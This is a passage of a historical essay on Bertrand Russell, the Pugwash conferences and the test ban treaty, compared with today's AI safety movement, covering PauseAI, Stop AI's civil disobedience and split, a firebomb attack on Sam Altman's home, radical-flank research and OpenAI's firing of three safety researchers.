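Russell's protests first caused trouble for Pugwash in its fundraising. In the autumn of 1960 Young approached the Wolfson Foundation, a British charity, where a General Redman thought a letter showing that the "Civil Disobedience Committee" had nothing to do with Pugwash would help. On 7 October Rotblat sent Russell a draft for both to sign and suggested they pause fundraising. The letter was on Pugwash's new headed paper, which named "The Earl Russell" as chairman. The summary in BRACERS (2014) does not record whether Russell signed the draft. Even if he did, the foundation could see that he led both groups.

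At the end of May 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report attacking Pugwash. Dodd maintained that the Soviet participants were tools of an international conspiracy and that the Americans who met them were its dupes. On 12 June Rotblat wrote to Russell about the report and asked him to explain his remark that Kennedy and Macmillan were "worse than Hitler". Russell answered that he had said it off the cuff at the end of a speech in Birmingham, and enclosed the wording he meant to publish in a pamphlet. Rotblat was defending Pugwash as a neutral meeting place while Russell, its chairman, was comparing the American president with Hitler. Nothing in the letters suggests that Dodd used the remark, and his report would have appeared without Russell's protests, because his main objection was to Americans meeting Soviet scientists at all.

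The American members dealt much more harshly with Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the first conference and for two of the next four. Eaton praised Khrushchev in public, likened American surveillance to the Gestapo's, and in 1960 accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet Union. He also talked about the conferences as if they were his own, and on 13 September 1960 a news agency quoted him explaining why "his" scientists would meet next in Moscow. Rabinowitch and the other two American members, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown, then published a letter stating that Eaton had not started the conferences and did not control them. He could attend future conferences only as a guest, and Pugwash would take no more of his money. Rotblat later dated this letter to 1959, but Sachse's documents show that it dates from 1960.

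The committee made no such statement about Russell, although he was organising lawbreaking and Eaton was not. This was probably because the Americans were the most exposed to anti-communist attack, and Eaton was in their newspapers every week. They also had much to lose that autumn. Jerome Wiesner, who soon became Kennedy's science adviser, told the September meeting that the Americans had spent two years trying to win their government's support and now seemed close to getting it. Russell's protests were mainly British news, and he rarely claimed to speak for Pugwash. It would also have been hard for Pugwash to disown him, because he had written its founding manifesto.

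Kraft and Sachse nevertheless find that in the early 1960s the committee came to see Russell, Pauling and Szilard as troublesome, for different reasons, and that all three became less involved. The letters suggest that not everyone felt this way about Russell. The committee sent him warm wishes when he was in Brixton Prison, and Rotblat was happy with the chapter on Pugwash in Russell's book *Has Man a Future?* In late 1961, when Pugwash's difficulties had left Rotblat "very much downcast", he told Russell that his letter of praise had given him new heart. The complaints more likely came from the Americans, and perhaps from Young's allies in Britain.

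Russell's protests seem to have done Pugwash little lasting harm, since Western governments grew more interested in it during the same years. The Moscow conference finally met in November 1960, a month after the launch of the Committee of 100. Kraft and Sachse treat the conference as a turning point, after which the American and British governments began sending advisers to Pugwash meetings.

### The London conference and the end of Russell's chairmanship

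Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962. About 50 people met in Cambridge in August to discuss disarmament, and about 200 met in London in September. The physicist Freeman Dyson reported in *Pugwash 1962* (1962) that everyone who attended both, as he did, found the Cambridge meeting more pleasant and much more useful. The London conference was held mainly so that a large group could take formal responsibility for Pugwash's future. It elected a new Continuing Committee from a wider range of countries and told it to hold only small, specialised meetings for the next four or five years, which confirmed the policy Russell had opposed in 1957.

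Russell opened the London conference. He had warned friends that the audience might hiss him because he now seemed disreputable beside such a respectable body, but he received a standing ovation. By his own account, everyone stood except Lord Hailsham, the British science minister, who stayed seated because of his office. When one of Eaton's staff later sent Russell an article about Pugwash's rise to respectability, he replied that the claim "should make us wary!"

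Accounts of how Russell's chairmanship ended are vague. He was still acting as chairman in the summer of 1962, and a week after the London conference Rotblat sent him letters to sign thanking its organisers. McMaster University's *Russell After Pugwash* puts his withdrawal "long before" that conference, and Sachse describes a gradual withdrawal as he turned to protest. Both accounts are accurate about the daily leadership, which Rotblat had held almost from the start.

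Russell's chairmanship seems most likely to have lapsed when the new committee replaced the old one. Britain's seats fell from three to two, and Rotblat told Russell who would be at the enlarged committee's first meeting, in February 1963, which suggests that Russell was not expected to run it. None of the letters or histories mentions a resignation or a dismissal. Pugwash (2013) describes Russell only as the movement's "natural head" in its early years and notes that the movement created a formal presidency in 1967. The London meeting was the last Pugwash meeting Russell took part in, but Rotblat kept visiting him after each conference to report on it.

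### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both Pugwash and the protesters had called for an end to testing, so the treaty is the best available way to judge what each achieved.

Rotblat counted it among Pugwash's first achievements. His best evidence came from Solly Zuckerman, a former senior scientific adviser to the British government who had taken part in the official negotiations. Zuckerman said that pressure from Pugwash "played a real part in pushing us along". He was in a position to know, but he had also attended Pugwash meetings and was speaking nearly thirty years after the event.

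Pugwash's record during the negotiations was less impressive. In December 1959 scientists from the two sides failed to agree on technical questions at the test-ban talks in Geneva. Rotblat called this a great blow, because Pugwash had always claimed that scientists could agree at least on technical matters. He hoped for a quick conference, but too few Americans with government connections would go to Moscow in April 1960. Sachse thinks that a meeting then might have helped the summit in Paris in May, which collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane. Pugwash needed people whom governments trusted, and they were the least willing to take a risk when a treaty was close. In May 1961 Rotblat got three American scientists to cable their Soviet colleagues and urge them to press Moscow for agreement, but the Soviet Union resumed testing within months.

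Late in 1962 Russell wrote to the New York Times in support of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would detect forbidden tests automatically. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who attended Pugwash meetings, disputed what Russell said about the scheme, and Rotblat checked the conference records and backed Russell. But the instruments mattered most for underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes and which the partial test ban treaty did not cover. Pugwash's technical work therefore did more for the comprehensive ban, which governments failed to agree on, than for the partial ban they signed.

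British Pugwash (2025) also states that links between American and Soviet Pugwash scientists gave their governments an unofficial channel during the Cuban missile crisis. That is possible, but the claim comes from the organisation itself, and Pugwash was not the only such channel. The American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until the treaty was signed. Such claims are hard to check because, as Kraft and Sachse point out, Pugwash scientists preferred to discuss sensitive business in person and wrote little of it down. The lack of documents therefore counts less against Pugwash than it would against most organisations, but it doesn't support the claims either.

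The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much more credit to the public. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) he argues that governments held back from testing largely because they feared public opinion at home and abroad. The terms of the treaty fit this view, since people feared fallout and the treaty banned the tests that spread it while letting the others continue. But the terms could also reflect what was easiest to verify. States could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance, without the inspections on Soviet soil that had held up the talks for years, so this was the easiest ban to agree on whatever the public thought.

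The timing fits Wittner's argument poorly, at least in Britain. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the same month as the Committee of 100's largest demonstration, and the treaty came when the Committee was falling apart. Protest could still have worked slowly, by making atmospheric tests embarrassing for any government that carried them out.

There are also reasons to doubt the scientists' influence. Paul Rubinson, in a study of scientists and the treaty, finds that the US government distrusted American Pugwash scientists and that donors avoided them for fear of seeming left-wing. Such scientists could pass on ideas, but they were unlikely to persuade a president who did not already want an agreement.

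Public alarm about fallout probably mattered more than Pugwash, because it gave governments a reason to want some kind of ban. Pugwash helped by keeping Soviet and Western scientists in touch and by familiarising officials with the technical problems. The fright that Kennedy and Khrushchev had over Cuba better explains why the treaty came in 1963, since both Pugwash and the public alarm had existed for at least five years by then.

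The treaty did not reduce anyone's arsenal, and France and China refused to sign it. The three powers that did sign moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons. Britain kept its bomb and the American submarines stayed at Holy Loch, so the Committee of 100 won none of its specific demands. Rotblat himself called the treaty limited in scope and only a brake on the arms race. States did not agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996.

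## The same choice in AI safety advocacy

People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction now face a choice of methods much like Russell's. For years most of them worked as insiders, either doing safety research at the companies building the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or advising governments. Since 2023 some have turned to protest, and the protesters have already split over whether to break the law.

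ControlAI, founded in 2023, mainly tries to persuade politicians and holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a statement on extinction risk, signed by British MPs and peers, as ControlAI's most notable achievement. The group has also sought publicity, hiring a blimp to fly over the AI Safety Summit in 2023.

The closest equivalent to Pugwash in AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI development. Their statement recalled that scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe, but it did not name Pugwash. The participants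 talk in private, as the Pugwash scientists did, but they sign public statements much more readily.

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is the main lawful protest group. It wants to pause training of the most powerful general AI systems temporarily. On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest ever protest specifically about AI. About a thousand people marched to Downing Street on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that two weeks later hundreds more joined a protest by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms.

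The London protests are growing, but they are much smaller than the first Aldermaston march, which set out with several thousand people. American protests have been smaller still. Sloan (2026), in *Stop AI march*, put a July crowd in San Francisco in the "low hundreds", and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people in September.

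### Stop AI's break with PauseAI

Stop AI began in 2024 after a dispute like the one between Collins and Russell. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as saying, "I kicked them out." The two men then founded Stop AI, which seeks a permanent international ban on AI that is at least as capable as humans.

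The split damaged PauseAI far less than Russell's departure damaged CND. Kirchner and Reichstadter were little known, and PauseAI's leaders stayed. PauseAI also kept more distance from the breakaway group. CND congratulated the Committee of 100 on its work a few months after the split, but PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) explained that she planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Her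 lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but a court quashed the subpoena.

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four charges, including trespass and unlawful assembly, according to San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports a sentence of 14 days less time served, or about a week. She began serving it on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

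Russell also served a week, and his imprisonment helped bring more than 12,000 people into central London. Kaufmyn's case got some international coverage, but only about 20 members came to the press conference before her trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Prison seems to bring a cause publicity mainly when the prisoner is already famous or there are hundreds of prisoners.

Stop AI had already been through a much worse crisis. In 2025 it chose a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction and more about harms people already felt. Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat. Hall says that in November, after the group refused Kirchner access to its funds, Kirchner hit him several times and told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me" (Morgan, 2026). Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and a member warned the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco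 offices. Callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people there, though members of Stop AI said they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner then disappeared.

PauseAI US publicly dissociated itself from the whole group, saying that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Both statements can be true if the protest took place before Stop AI was founded, but the episode shows how hard it is for a small movement to keep its factions separate.

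Expelling the lawbreakers did not fully protect PauseAI either. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with attempted murder, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there after being told it would.

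Both groups condemned the attack, but reporters still questioned Elmore about it while she was in Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Unlike CND, PauseAI can expel people, and it vets its volunteers and requires them to obey the law. But anyone could join its chat server, and a stranger's presence there was enough to link PauseAI to the attack.

### What research finds about radical flanks

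These events suggest a harmful radical flank effect, but research on other movements is more encouraging. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, says that radical groups can help by drawing attention to an issue, but can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if they turn violent. Her example of a helpful group is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Rogers's organisation credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes.

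Experiments have found both effects. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people in six experiments read about protests of varying severity. They supported a movement less when its members did things like blocking highways or damaging property. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), 2,772 people online read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and about a second group in the same movement whose agenda and tactics varied. When the second group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more because it seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

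Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The change was small, with overall support for Friends of the Earth rising from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group, so other causes are hard to rule out. Rogers was one of the researchers, so the study does not independently support what she told Transformer.

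The findings are consistent if groups that break the law lose support themselves but make lawful groups in the same movement look reasonable. PauseAI would benefit in this way only if people knew that it and Stop AI are different groups, and their similar names make them easy to confuse. None of these studies was about AI. The 2022 experiments counted violence among the radical tactics, so their results seem to contradict Rogers's warning, but reading a description in an online survey is a weak test of how people respond to a real firebomb.

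### Access against pressure

Transformer lists insiders' achievements as the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruits technical experts to test models, and the safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Safety researchers also persuaded companies to give them significant computing power. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Insiders had won these measures without building enough public support to protect them.

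The writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement would make things worse. He expects its message to become crude and its proposals unworkable, and warns that the movement exposes serious organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". The Wolfson Foundation had much the same worry about Pugwash in 1960. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI evaluation, fears that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would leave well-informed people outnumbered, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

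Rogers replied that many technical people underestimate the public and can be rude about involving it, though she thought the fear of political polarisation was more reasonable. PauseAI US shares that fear. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, said the movement must avoid "at all costs" a partisan divide like the one over climate change. The group tries to do this by welcoming anyone who accepts its proposals, whatever their reasons.

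The protests of 2026 make Leicht's worry about a broad coalition easy to understand. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the February marchers that "we do not agree on everything", according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March among the partners in a national walkout on 20 October. CND also had a varied membership, but it had one demand that everybody could understand. "Freeze AI" comes close to that, though a nurse worried about her job and a researcher worried about extinction may want to freeze different things.

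The main argument for working from the outside is that insiders depend on the companies they want to restrain. De Simone complained that some safety advocates still treat certain companies as "good guys" when all of them are in the same race. Critics call the result "safetywashing", meaning that safety work improves a company's reputation without changing what the company does. Companies and investors also have plenty of influence. In August 2025, a network of political funds backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

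Protests against such companies have achieved little so far. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days in September 2025, and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, did the same for a week outside Google DeepMind's. The press covered both strikes, but neither company responded. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took twenty years to end the trade and about thirty more to end slavery, which is too long for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

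### The OpenAI dismissals

In the autumn of 2026, a dispute at OpenAI tested how freely insiders could speak. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had kept to "the working norms of the time". They wrote that OpenAI had encouraged staff to consult independent experts, and that if normal conduct could now get people fired, nobody would know what was allowed. They worried that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

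Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, while OpenAI investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information. It called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing the three for raising safety concerns.

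Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a written rule that the company had rarely enforced, but outsiders cannot judge whether they did without knowing what they shared. Either way, OpenAI decided which outside contacts were acceptable and could end a researcher's access at once. A company's confidentiality rules limit what its staff may tell others, unlike Pugwash's confidentiality, which protected its participants.

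Despite this case, AI company staff can apparently say that AI may kill everyone and keep their jobs. Korbak and his colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. An Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and protesters took his warning to Downing Street in September, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported. Telling an outside evaluator about a particular incident seems riskier, although an evaluator probably needs such details more than another warning.

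### Where the comparison fails

Russell's opponents were governments, and British voters could in principle elect one that would give up the bomb. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and the public cannot vote them out. The protesters have not settled on a target. In February they asked company heads to publicly support a pause, and in November they marched on the prime minister's residence. PauseAI wants a treaty that would stop every developer at once, which is unlike unilateral disarmament. Reichstadter came closer to a unilateral demand when he called on Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did.

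Insiders in AI safety also have more to lose than most Western scientists at Pugwash did. Most of those scientists did not work for the governments they hoped to influence, and a participant who caused trouble risked little more than losing the next invitation. AI safety researchers at the companies can lose their salaries and the access to unreleased models that makes their advice valuable. The Soviet scientists may be the better comparison, because their government chose and briefed them, though they had far more to fear than dismissal.

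Nobody in AI has held both of Russell's positions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to create modern AI, is famous and left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, but he does not lead a protest movement or a private forum of scientists. Miller was an AI safety researcher at Oxford while he led PauseAI UK. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, comes closest. He founded Evitable, a group that informs and organises the public, and at Kaufmyn's press conference he urged people to take non-violent direct action. Neither Miller nor Krueger is nearly as well known as Russell was in 1960, and neither runs anything like Pugwash.
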